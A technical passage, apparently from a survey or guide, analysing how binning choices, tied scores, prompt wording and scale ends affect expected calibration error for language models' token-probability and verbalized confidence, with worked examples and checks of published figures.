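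The largest gap between the two binning methods came from a much better calibrated result. Skywork-32B answered 84.7% of the LiveBench reasoning questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.074 for equal-width bins and 0.053 for equal-mass bins. When a model's overall error is small, it is more likely to be underconfident at some confidence values, which can cancel overconfidence at others in the same bin. But DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.081 with both kinds of bin on the same questions.

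Coarseness alone also doesn't necessarily change ECE. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Qwen3-32B stated at most 12 different values on any of four classification tasks, and its average ECE was 0.235. When the evaluators weighted the digits by their token probabilities, the scores took at least 630 different values per task, but the average ECE was almost the same, at 0.234. The weighting changed the scores as well as the number of ties, so the two effects might have offset each other. A simpler explanation is that the model was overconfident across most of the confidence range in both cases.

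In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared verbalized confidence with token scores for five open models on four datasets and measured how much various choices shifted the difference in ECE between the two. Replacing ten-bin ECE with bin-free estimators shifted that difference by at most 0.027 on average, while changing the prompt used to compute the token score shifted it by 0.287. The verbalized scores had an average ECE of 0.433, so these were mostly very overconfident models, for which the inequality would predict a small effect. Kim and Kang still ask researchers to report their estimator and bins.

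When a model states only one confidence value, a bin has no different values to merge. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI models on GSM8K, where o1 stated 100% confidence on nearly every answer and was right 96.4% of the time. They report a calibration error of 4%, which is the gap between 100% and 96.4% after rounding. Their measure is the square root of the average squared gap, which equals ECE when there is only one value.

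The inequality can also be used to check published figures. The root-mean-square measure is never smaller than ECE for the same groups, so it can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy either. Han and colleagues also tested the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions. o1 had a mean confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 8.0%, a gap of 85 percentage points, but its reported calibration error is 83%. The figures for o3-mini (96%, 13.4% and 80%) and o4-mini (77%, 18.1% and 57%) have the same problem, and rounding is too small to explain it. If the groups covered all the answers and used mean scores, each model's three figures can't describe the same set of answers. Han and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but it hardly affects the conclusion that o1 was severely overconfident.

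An evaluator can look for cancellation by reporting the gap between mean confidence and accuracy over the whole test set next to ECE. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of verbalized confidence with 200 multiple-choice questions, reports both. If the absolute gap equals the binned ECE, the errors of all bins are in the same direction. If ECE is clearly larger, some bins are overconfident and others underconfident. On this test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on questions about spatial reasoning and the exact wording of well-known books, but slightly underconfident on questions it could only guess. Nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, so ten bins kept the two groups separate.

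The comparison detects opposite errors only when they fall in different bins. To find errors that cancel within a bin, the evaluator has to compare binned ECE with per-value ECE. Even per-value ECE can't detect errors that cancel among answers with the same score, such as overconfidence at 0.90 on history questions and underconfidence at 0.90 on chemistry questions.

### Equal-mass bins and tied scores

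Equal-mass bins are a sensible response to the empty bins that coarse scores leave on an equal-width scale. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses them on the grounds that sparse bins make ECE estimates vary too much. It sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into bins of equal size, using a formula that gives 11 bins for its 1,000 test items. In its additional tests with equal-mass bins, *Calibration without Ground Truth* also sorts the answers and divides them into groups whose sizes differ by at most one.

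Bins with equal numbers of answers work well when the scores are all different. With coarse scores, some bin boundaries must fall between answers with the same score. In Dai and Wang's tests, GPT-5.2 reported a confidence of 95 for 40.8% of the MMLU questions, or about 408 of 1,000 answers. Ten bins of 100 answers each would have to spread those answers over at least five bins, and the scores give no basis for deciding which answer goes into which bin.

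Splitting a group is the reverse of merging, so it can only raise ECE or leave it unchanged. How much it rises depends on chance. Take a model that always states 0.90 and has a true accuracy of 90%, so that it is perfectly calibrated. In a sample of m answers, the measured accuracy typically misses 0.90 by a small amount, and the average size of the miss is about

0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / m).

For one group of 1,000 answers, this comes to about 0.008. For ten bins of 100 answers, it is about 0.024 per bin, so the ECE, which averages over the bins, is also about 0.024. Splitting the same answers, which all have the same confidence, into ten bins therefore roughly triples the measured error of a perfectly calibrated model. In a reliability diagram, the bins would appear as ten points in a vertical line at a confidence of 0.90, with accuracies mostly between 0.87 and 0.93.

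The scatter matters much less for a badly calibrated model. If the model always states 0.90 but is right only 75% of the time, nearly every bin of 100 answers will have an accuracy below 0.90. The gaps will vary in size, but their average will stay at about 0.15. Random variation raises ECE here only when it pushes some bins above the diagonal. This is another reason Zeng and colleagues' two sets of figures agree so well for overconfident models.

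The calculation of 0.024 assumes that the tied answers are in random order. The actual order depends on the sorting code and the test file, and some orders give a much larger error. Suppose the software keeps tied answers in their original order and the file lists questions by subject. A model that always states 0.90 might be right on all the questions in the first half of the file and 80% of those in the second half. Its overall accuracy is 90% and its per-value ECE is 0, but each of the ten bins has a gap of about 0.10, so the binned ECE is about 0.10. The gaps reflect a real difference in accuracy between subjects, but that difference is unrelated to stated confidence, which is the same for every answer.

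A programming mistake can produce an even larger error. If the code stores each answer as a (score, outcome) pair, with outcome 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and sorts the pairs, Python by default breaks ties by outcome, so the wrong answers at 0.90 come before the correct ones. If 900 of 1,000 answers at 0.90 are correct, the first of ten equal-count bins contains all 100 wrong answers and has a gap of +0.90. The other nine contain only correct answers and have gaps of −0.10. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.18, even though the model has no calibration error.

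Other software computes cut points from the sorted scores and assigns each answer to a bin by comparing its score with them. Tied answers then always stay together, but several cut points can be identical. For the model that always states 0.90, every cut point is 0.90, so the software has to drop the duplicates and the evaluator gets one bin instead of the ten equal-mass bins requested. A model with four stated values can fill at most four bins. The ECE satisfies the inequality again, but the bins no longer hold equal numbers of answers, so "ten equal-mass bins" no longer describes the method accurately.

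### How far the bins moved the result for GPT-5.2

Dai and Wang recomputed ECE for GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick on MMLU with different bins. They did this for the ordinary scale from 0 to 100 and for a scale from 0 to 20, after converting all scores to the range from 0 to 1:

| Model and scale | 10 equal-width bins | 15 equal-width bins | 20 equal-width bins | 10 equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
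| GPT-5.2, 0 to 100 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2, 0 to 20 | 0.051 or 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| Maverick, 0 to 100 | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.145 | 0.078 |
| Maverick, 0 to 20 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.075 |

On the ordinary scale, GPT-5.2's highest ECE is twice its lowest, although its answers and stated confidences are the same throughout. Dai and Wang attribute the instability to scores clustering on a few values, so that a small change in the number of bins can move many answers into different bins at once.

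By the inequality, splitting the ten equal-width bins into twenty could not lower the ECE, and it rose from 0.082 to 0.102. The rise means that some of the ten wider bins contained both overconfident and underconfident values, but it does not establish that GPT-5.2 was truly underconfident at any of them. The model used 23 different values on MMLU, and the 20 less common ones shared only about 168 answers, or roughly eight each. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated at those values, with an accuracy of around 80%, chance alone could increase the per-value ECE by up to about 0.02, which is as large as the rise from ten to twenty bins.

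The lower ECE for equal-mass bins, 0.051 against 0.082, is harder to explain, because splitting ties would raise ECE. The fall must come from equal-mass bins that combine answers from several equal-width bins with opposite errors. This is most likely in the lower part of the scale, where GPT-5.2 gave few answers and a bin of 100 must cover a wide range. For ECE to fall by 0.031 over 1,000 answers, the errors in each direction must total at least 15.5 correct answers. That is possible, but Dai and Wang publish accuracy only for the most common confidence value, so readers can't check whether the errors at other values were large enough. They also don't state which edge their bins include or how they treated ties. They list the paper, its source files, its figures and citation data as public, but don't mention evaluation code or the models' responses.

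Some of their numbers are also inconsistent. They write that ECE varies by up to about 13% between ten and twenty bins for GPT-5.2, but 0.102 is 24% higher than 0.082. Their main MMLU table gives an ECE of 0.07 for the same model on the same scale, and 0.10 for Maverick, which has 0.115 in the table above. The ten-bin ECE for GPT-5.2 on the scale from 0 to 20 is 0.054 in one table and 0.051 in another. These discrepancies are smaller than the difference between equal-width and equal-mass bins, but about as large as the change from ten bins to fifteen. The evidence that the choice of bins affects ECE for these models is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect.

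Dai and Wang conclude that the ranking of scales is stable, because the 0–20 scale has a lower ECE than the 0–100 scale with ten, fifteen and twenty equal-width bins. The ranking also holds with equal-mass bins, but the advantage of the 0–20 scale almost disappears. With ten bins, changing from equal-width to equal-mass reduces the difference in ECE from 0.028 to 0.003 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.033 to 0.003 for Maverick.

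A ranking by ECE that holds across binning rules is more convincing when the differences also persist. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* compared Laya's published confidence scores with two corrected versions. With ten equal-width bins, the average ECE was 0.143 for the published scores, 0.108 after one correction and 0.073 after the other. With ten equal-mass bins, it was 0.141, 0.105 and 0.091. The gap between the two corrections narrowed, but both had a much lower ECE than the published scores under all five binning rules tested.

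## Why token-probability curves look smoother than verbalized ones

Reliability diagrams of token scores usually show a fairly even curve over much of the scale, while diagrams of verbalized confidence show a few scattered points or a jagged line. Most of this difference comes from how many distinct values each score takes and how many answers each point represents. Smoothness is a poor guide to calibration, because a smooth curve can have a larger ECE than a jagged one. Studies also disagree about which score is better calibrated, partly because a token score depends heavily on the text before the answer.

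### How answers become a curve

Token scores are continuous, so almost every answer in a test set has its own value. If the scores for the 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions are spread evenly over the scale, each of ten bins holds about 122 answers. Each point in the diagram then averages many answers with slightly different scores, which smooths out most of the random variation. Averaging also hides any real differences within a bin, which is one reason binned ECE means something different for continuous scores than for coarse ones.

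A point on the curve varies more by chance when it is computed from fewer answers. For n answers with accuracy a, the standard error of the accuracy (the typical size of its random error) is √(a(1 − a) / n). This is largest at 50% accuracy, where it equals 0.5 / √n. With 122 answers it is at most 0.045, but with 8 answers at 50% accuracy it is 0.18.

Verbalized confidence can leave even fewer than eight answers at a value, as Llama 2 Chat 70B's counts on CommonsenseQA show from 0.5 upwards:

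| Stated value | Answers | Largest possible standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 23 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 221 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 955 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 0.29 |

Half of these points represent three answers or fewer. The point at 0.9 represents only two, so its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the curve might rise or fall sharply just to the right of 0.8 regardless of the model's real calibration there.

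Plotting software often makes this worse by joining neighbouring points with a straight line. On ConfidenceBench, for example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated confidences fall mostly into two groups, near 25% and above 80%. A line joining them would cross more than half of the scale, where the model gave almost no answers. Bar charts avoid the line, but they make an empty bin look the same as a bin in which every answer was wrong.

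### A smooth line with the larger error

An invented example separates smoothness from calibration. Suppose that the true chance p of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 over a large test set, and that one score is always halfway between p and 1:

score = (1 + p) / 2

An answer with probability p of being correct gets a score of s = (1 + p)/2, so a 60% chance gives a score of 0.80. Answers with a score of s are therefore correct with probability 2s − 1, and the reliability curve is a straight line from (0.75, 0.50) to (1.00, 1.00). The gap between score and accuracy is (1 − p)/2, which shrinks steadily from 0.25 to 0 as p rises from 0.5 to 1. The average gap, which is the ECE, is 0.125.

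A second score for the same answers takes only three values:

| True chance p | Share of answers | Score | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 40% | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 40% | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 20% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The coarse score has an ECE of 0.12, slightly lower than the continuous score's, although its diagram has only three points. In a test of 1,000 answers, those points would also be more precise. The point at 0.80 would represent 400 answers and have a standard error of 0.024. If the evaluator divided the continuous score into 25 bins to show its straight line, each bin would hold about 40 answers, with standard errors of up to 0.08, and the line would look jagged.

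Either score could be corrected to give an ECE of 0. Replacing every continuous score s with 2s − 1 would move the line onto the diagonal, and restating 0.80 and 0.90 as 0.60 and 0.80 would do the same for the three points. Calibration depends on the distance from the diagonal, which the smoothness of a line does not show.

### Token scores that crowd together

Token probabilities can all differ and still fall into only one or two bins. If a model gives its chosen option letters probabilities such as 0.982, 0.9971 and 0.9996, ten equal-width bins put all of those answers in the top bin. One possible cause is fine-tuning chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. According to Tian and colleagues, this encourages a model to concentrate its probability on the preferred answer instead of matching how often each possible answer occurs.

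The definition of the token score also affects where answers fall on the diagram. Suppose a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.30, the other three option letters 0.10 between them, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.60. The raw token score for B is 0.30. Some evaluators divide it by the total probability of the valid letters, which gives 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If the questions have only two options and the model always chooses the more probable one, every normalized score is at least 0.5, so the left half of the diagram is empty.

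Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed ECE with both raw and normalized scores for five open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each model on five sets of questions with five prompt versions per set, for a total of 125 combinations. The two ECEs differed by 0.149 on average. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B on SST-2, a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, where one prompt gave an ECE of 0.891 with raw scores and 0.066 with normalized ones. Normalizing can only raise a score, so the raw scores must have been far too low. Since accuracy cannot exceed 1, they averaged about 0.11 at most, and nearly all of the answers would have been at the left edge of a reliability diagram.

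Sampling can also produce coarse scores. Some evaluators sample several answers to a question and use the share that agree with a given answer as its confidence. With k samples, that share can take at most k + 1 values. Tian and colleagues' well-known comparison of verbalized confidence with sampling frequencies is therefore between two coarse scores. With GPT-3.5, they found that taking 20 samples per question instead of ten did not meaningfully improve calibration.

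### Which signal is better calibrated

Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat 70B on three question sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA. When a model gave one guess and its probability in the same reply, verbalized confidence had a lower ECE than the sampling frequencies in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, and the three exceptions all involved a Claude model. For GPT-4, verbalized confidence reduced ECE from 0.078 to 0.024 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.219 to 0.201 on SciQ. After temperature scaling, which adjusts all the confidences with one fitted number, verbalized confidence had the lower ECE in all 15 combinations.

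These results are from 2023 and do not show how verbalized confidence compares with scores computed from token probabilities. Sampling frequency and verbalized confidence also did not always describe the same answer, because the frequency applied to the most common of ten sampled answers and the verbalized confidence applied to the guess in a separate reply.

In later studies with true token scores, those scores are often, though not always, better calibrated than verbalized confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of confidence score for 11 models. On SciQ, the average ECE was 0.08 for a token score and 0.15 for verbalized confidence. On PopQA, which includes questions about little-known people and things, it was 0.39 and 0.61. Boosted probability, another score computed from token probabilities, had an ECE of 0.18 on SciQ, higher than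 that of verbalized confidence. Its values are also continuous, so continuity can't explain the other token score's advantage.

The result can also depend on the model. *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA. Vicuna's token scores had an ECE of 0.05, against 0.38 for its stated percentages. GPT-3.5's percentages had the lower ECE, 0.01 against 0.04 for its token scores. But on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, GPT-3.5's percentages had the higher ECE, 0.25 against 0.11.

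Some other figures in the same study cannot be right. For Vicuna's confidence on CoQA, stated in phrases such as "very high", the reported ECE is 0.00 and the reported Brier score is 0.45. With ten bins and an ECE of zero, the Brier score cannot exceed about 0.30, because outcomes within a bin have a variance of at most 0.25 and confidence scores within a bin differ by at most 0.1. The TriviaQA figures for stated percentages are consistent with their Brier scores.

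### Diagrams that show both signals

The opening figure in Tian and colleagues' paper has separate bar charts for GPT-3.5's sampling frequencies and its verbalized confidence on SciQ. The height of a bar is the accuracy in that bin, and darker bars contain more answers, so a tall, pale bar represents high accuracy on only a few answers. According to the caption, the sampling frequencies are consistently overconfident and the verbalized scores are better calibrated. Since both scores are coarse, the figure cannot show the usual contrast between a smooth token-probability curve and a ragged verbalized one.

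Ulmer and colleagues compare ten-bin reliability diagrams of Vicuna's token scores and verbalized confidence on TriviaQA, with the percentage of answers printed in each bar. They conclude that verbalized methods usually produce little variety in scores. GPT-3.5's scores varied somewhat more but showed the same general pattern. Vicuna's stated percentages were also almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.79 for the token scores. Sparse bins can't explain the difference in ECE between the two methods, because a bin with few answers has little weight in the total. If every bin was overconfident, the verbalized ECE of 0.38 and an accuracy of 58% imply that Vicuna's average stated confidence was about 96%.

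Karmakar and Chatterjee give the most direct comparison because they plot the token-probability and verbalized curves for the same answers in the same panel. They show one panel for each of their five main models on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions with ten options each. After each answer, they asked for a probability between 0 and 1 in a follow-up prompt. They left out prompt versions for which fewer than 80% of the replies contained a readable number.

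| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token scores | ECE, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

The verbalized curve is far below the diagonal in all five panels, and the token curve is generally closer. But Gemma's token scores differ from its accuracy by about half the scale on average, so its token curve must also be far from the diagonal. The diagrams leave out bins with fewer than five answers, which removes the most erratic points, but a bin of five answers with 50% accuracy still has a standard error of 0.22.

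The verbalized overconfidence on MMLU-Pro is real miscalibration. For four of the five models, the ECE equals the difference between mean confidence and accuracy to within 0.001, so nearly all the errors are in the same direction and no choice of equal-width bins could have cancelled them. Llama-3.2-3B is the exception, with an ECE of 0.625 and a difference of 0.600. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, verbalized confidence was still worse than the token scores for every model.

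The token figures are less secure. In the appendix, Mistral's mean token score is 0.217 above its accuracy. ECE can't be smaller than that difference if both figures describe the same answers, but the main table gives 0.125. Correcting it to 0.217 would not change the conclusion, since that is still far below 0.707. But the conclusion does not extend to easier tasks. On the other four question sets, the difference in ECE ranged from about 0.32 in favour of verbalized confidence to 0.30 in favour of token scores.

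### The same answers after different text

A token score depends on the text before the answer, so one answer can have many token scores. To measure how much this matters, Kim and Kang first gave each model the confidence prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration* and recorded the answer, the verbalized confidence and whether the answer was correct. They then kept all three fixed and computed the answer's token score after different text. They did this for 20 combinations of five models and four question sets.

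In the simplest version, the model receives only the question and the word "Answer:", and its reply begins with the recorded answer. A second version moves "Answer:" to the start of the reply. The third uses the full confidence prompt, with "Guess:" at the start of the reply, as when the model first produced the answer. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations:

| Text before the answer | Mean token score | ECE | AUROC |
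|---|---|---|---|
| Question, then "Answer:" in the prompt | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Question, then "Answer:" in the reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Confidence prompt, then "Guess:" in the reply | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The verbalized scores had an ECE of 0.433 and an AUROC of 0.702 throughout.

The first and last rows have almost the same ECE for opposite reasons. After the bare question, the mean token score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the confidence prompt, it was above the accuracy in all 20. Diagrams of both sets of scores might look smooth, but the first would have most of its answers on the left, above the diagonal, and the second would have most of its answers further right, below the diagonal.

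The average ECEs also hide large changes in individual combinations. Switching from the bare question to the confidence prompt shifted the ECE difference between the two signals by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the average size of that difference after the bare question (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations, the switch reversed which signal had the lower ECE, and in all eight the 95% confidence intervals supported a clear difference under both prompts. There were also eight reversals with 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 50 equal-width bins.

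Accuracy explains much of the pattern in ECE. Low token scores are close to a model's accuracy when it is usually wrong, but too low when it is usually right. The token score was better calibrated after the confidence prompt in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50%, and after the bare question in every combination with accuracy below 50%. The AUROC of the token scores also rose in all 20 combinations. Rescaling that preserves the order of the answers cannot change AUROC, so the order must have changed too.

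Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess, which raised the mean token score from 0.185 to 0.562 even without any mention of confidence. This is plausibly because a model often answers a bare question with a full sentence, so it assigns little probability to a one-word answer as the start of its reply. In the multiple-choice version, where even the simplest prompt asked for a letter alone, ECE shifted by at most 0.057 for four of the five models. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, it shifted by 0.148 and 0.343 on the two question sets. Larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed shifts of 0.31 to 0.36 with free-text answers, so the effect is not limited to small models.

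This also helps explain why token scores seem much more stable in Xia and colleagues' experiments. They reworded the instruction in ten ways, and the token score for equivalent answers had an average standard deviation of only about 0.06 on SciQ. But every version demanded a concise answer, so none made the change that most affected Kim and Kang's scores. Verbalized confidence varied even less, by about 0.01. Some of that stability may reflect coarseness, since a model that states 0.9 for almost everything will also state it after most rewordings.

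Kim and Kang conclude that no single text is a neutral choice for computing token scores. If a system uses the score to decide whether to give its own answer, they recommend computing it after the prompt that produced the answer. A correction fitted to scores from one prompt may not work for scores from another. When they fitted a correction to scores computed after the bare question and applied it to scores computed after the confidence prompt, or the reverse, the Brier score was on average 0.05 to 0.15 worse than with a correction fitted to the matching prompt.

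## How calibration error differs across the score range

ECE averages over all of a model's answers, so it depends most on the parts of the scale with the most answers. For verbalized confidence, that is usually the region near 100%. Low scores can be far from the model's accuracy at those scores and still have little effect on ECE, because the model rarely states them. To compare regions, an evaluator needs to know both the size of the error within each region and how much it contributes to the total.

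### Size of the gap and share of the total

With coarse scores, an evaluator can estimate the gap separately at each common value. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) calls this gap the calibration error at a given confidence level. For a region that covers several values or bins, the gap is the average absolute gap over the answers in the region. The region's contribution to ECE is its gap multiplied by its share of all answers. These contributions add up to the ECE if no bin crosses a boundary between regions.

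Suppose that, of 1,000 answers, 20 have scores below 0.5, with a regional gap of 0.40, and 900 have scores near the top, with a regional gap of 0.05. The low region contributes 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008 to the ECE, and the high region contributes 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. The high region contributes more than five times as much error even though its gap is one-eighth as large. Halving that gap would lower the ECE by about 0.023, whereas completely correcting the low scores would lower it by only 0.008.

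A result for Laya in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* shows the same thing with real answers. In one group of 270 questions, the model was overconfident by 0.24 on scores from 0.6 to 0.8 and by 0.23 on scores from 0.8 to 1.0. The lower range has 19 answers and the upper one 240, so they contribute about 0.017 and 0.204 to the group's ECE. The guide places the overconfidence between 0.6 and 0.8, where the gap is slightly larger, but scores above 0.8 contribute about twelve times as much to the error.

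Laya's net overconfidence across all question groups in this test was 0.027. Single groups contributed as much as 0.057, but underconfidence in other groups offset part of the error.

### Accuracy at the most common value

Dai and Wang report each model's accuracy at its most common confidence value, which is enough to estimate how much that value contributes to the model's calibration error. The gaps and contributions below are calculated from their averages over three question sets. The paper does not report the contributions.

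| Model | Most common value | Share of answers | Accuracy there | Gap | Contribution | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | +0.10 | 0.042 | 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | +0.11 | 0.039 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | +0.12 | 0.061 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | +0.14 | 0.054 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | +0.21 | 0.144 | 0.15 |
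| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | +0.29 | 0.162 | 0.17 |

Answers with a stated confidence of 100 appear to account for about 95% of the ECE for Gemini and Qwen3-30B, and answers at 95 appear to account for about half of it for GPT-5.2. These shares are approximate, partly because other values in the same bin can offset the error at the most common value.

For Gemini, 95% is probably too high. The middle 90% of its reports span only 6.9 points, and most reports are 100, so about 95% of them must be 93 or higher. Even if the remaining 5% averaged 70, the mean confidence would be about 0.97. With an accuracy of 78%, the ECE would then be at least about 0.19 instead of 0.15, and answers at 100 would supply roughly three quarters of it. Gemini's reported AUROC of 0.79 is also inconsistent with the published shares and accuracies, which allow at most about 0.65 on any of the three question sets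 because too many wrong answers have a confidence of 100.

The accuracies in the table are also suspiciously regular. For all six models, accuracy at the most common value falls by exactly four points from MMLU to GSM8K and by another four from GSM8K to TruthfulQA, while overall accuracy falls by one to ten points over the same steps. Such an exact match across six models is unlikely to be chance, and Dai and Wang do not comment on it, so the contributions are best read as rough estimates.

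If the figures are even roughly right, a model's most common confidence value is a weak guide to whether its answer is correct, because accuracy at that value is only one to nine percentage points above the model's overall accuracy on the same questions. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 for between 41% and 43% of the questions in each set, but the gap between confidence and accuracy at 95 grew from 0.06 on MMLU to 0.14 on TruthfulQA. The contribution of those answers to ECE more than doubled because the TruthfulQA questions were harder and the stated confidence stayed the same.

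### What the ends of the scale allow

At a stated confidence of 1, any wrong answer makes a model overconfident, and underconfidence is impossible because accuracy can't exceed 1. At 0, only underconfidence is possible. In general, the gap at a stated confidence s, measured as s minus accuracy, must lie between s − 1 and s. At 0.95, for example, a model can be underconfident by at most 0.05 but overconfident by as much as 0.95.

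This limit determines the direction of the error at 100%, but not its size. If about a fifth of Gemini's answers at 100% are wrong, that is real miscalibration. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 at 100% is much weaker evidence of general overconfidence, because any model that makes an occasional mistake there will have one.

The ends of the scale can also turn random variation into a one-sided error. Suppose a model is right on 98% of a set of easy questions, and its confidence varies around that figure by 0.10 in either direction, equally often. Because the scale stops at 1.00, the model states 0.88 half the time and 1.00 the other half. Its mean confidence is 0.94, so it is underconfident by 0.04 overall. If its stated confidence is unrelated to which answers are right, it is overconfident by 0.02 at 1.00 and underconfident by 0.10 at 0.88. The same process near 0 produces overconfidence on average.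 An evaluator could easily mistake these errors, called scale-end effects, for a bias in how the model judges its answers.

Grading mistakes also have a one-sided effect at the top of the score range. If a model is always right when it states 100% confidence, but the grader marks 3% of those correct answers as wrong, the measured gap will be 0.03. There are no wrong answers at that score that the grader could mistakenly mark as correct to offset the gap.

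On multiple-choice questions, the lowest practical confidence score is the accuracy of a random guess. ffrench-Constant and colleagues told models that 25 means a random guess among four options. One of their question types asks for facts that a model can't know without special access, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given date. High-performing models tended to state 25% on these questions but were right far more often than that. Their guesses may have been better than random, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 50 such questions, each asked three times.

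Some of the 25% scores in that benchmark came from the scoring rule. When a model refused to answer or gave an unreadable reply, ffrench-Constant and colleagues picked an answer at random and assigned it 25% confidence. This affected 18.7% of GPT-5 Nano's responses. They had good reason to count refusals, since leaving them out would favour models that refuse the hardest questions. But random choices are right about a quarter of the time, so the rule makes the model look better calibrated at 25% than its own low scores might warrant.

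### Errors at five confidence levels

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) measured calibration separately at each of five stated confidence levels. They gave 24 models the same 200 proofs, each transforming one expression into another by applying listed equations. Each proof was missing a run of steps, about 12 on average. The model had to supply valid steps or answer that none existed, which was true in only 7 cases. A program checked the answers, so the measured accuracy did not depend on a human or language-model judge.

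The models also stated their confidence as a whole number from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect). Arkoudas and Batzoglou first asked for a number between 0 and 1, but switched to five levels after finding that the models used only a small fixed set of values. To calculate ECE, they converted the levels to probabilities of 0.05, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.95.

For almost all models, the largest errors were at levels 4 and 5. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, each claimed that about 150 fillable gaps could not be filled, with a median confidence of 4. Only three models had an ECE below 0.2:

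| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Error at level 5 | Largest error at any level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini have the same ECE but very different errors at level 5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. The published errors don't show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a model can be underconfident by at most 0.05 at this level, and Gemini's error of 0.12 must be overconfidence. Its accuracy was therefore about 83%. GPT-5.2's smaller error could be in either direction, so its accuracy was either about 94% or about 96%.

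Claude's error of 0.05 could mean that 90% of its answers at level 5 were correct, or that all of them were. If all were correct, the whole error would come from the conversion, since the prompt describes level 5 as perfect confidence but Arkoudas and Batzoglou count it as 0.95.

The published results do not include the number of answers at each confidence level, but overall accuracy limits what those numbers could be. GPT-5.2 answered 61% of the problems correctly. If it was right about 95% of the time at level 5, it can have used that level for no more than about 65% of its answers, since otherwise its overall accuracy would be higher. By the same reasoning, Claude used level 5 for less than half of its answers. Both models must have stated lower confidence on many problems, including many that they got wrong. Gemini's accuracy at level 5 is almost the same as its overall accuracy, so it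 may have used level 5 for nearly every answer.

All of this evidence comes from one type of abstract problem, but it shows that even a model that fails more than half of the problems need not have a large calibration error at the top of the scale.

### Thin regions and maximum calibration error

Gemini's error of 0.75 in the last column of the table is based on at most about 33 of the 200 answers, and possibly just one or two. Each level contributes its error times its share of the answers to ECE, and Gemini's total ECE is only 0.12.

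The largest gap in any bin is called the maximum calibration error (MCE):

MCE = max |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, over all bins b that contain answers.

Maximum calibration error is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. Unlike ECE, it does not weight a bin by its number of answers. *Classifier Calibration* describes it as very sensitive to small bins, although in that survey's example the largest gap is in the largest bin. Coarse scores often produce small bins.

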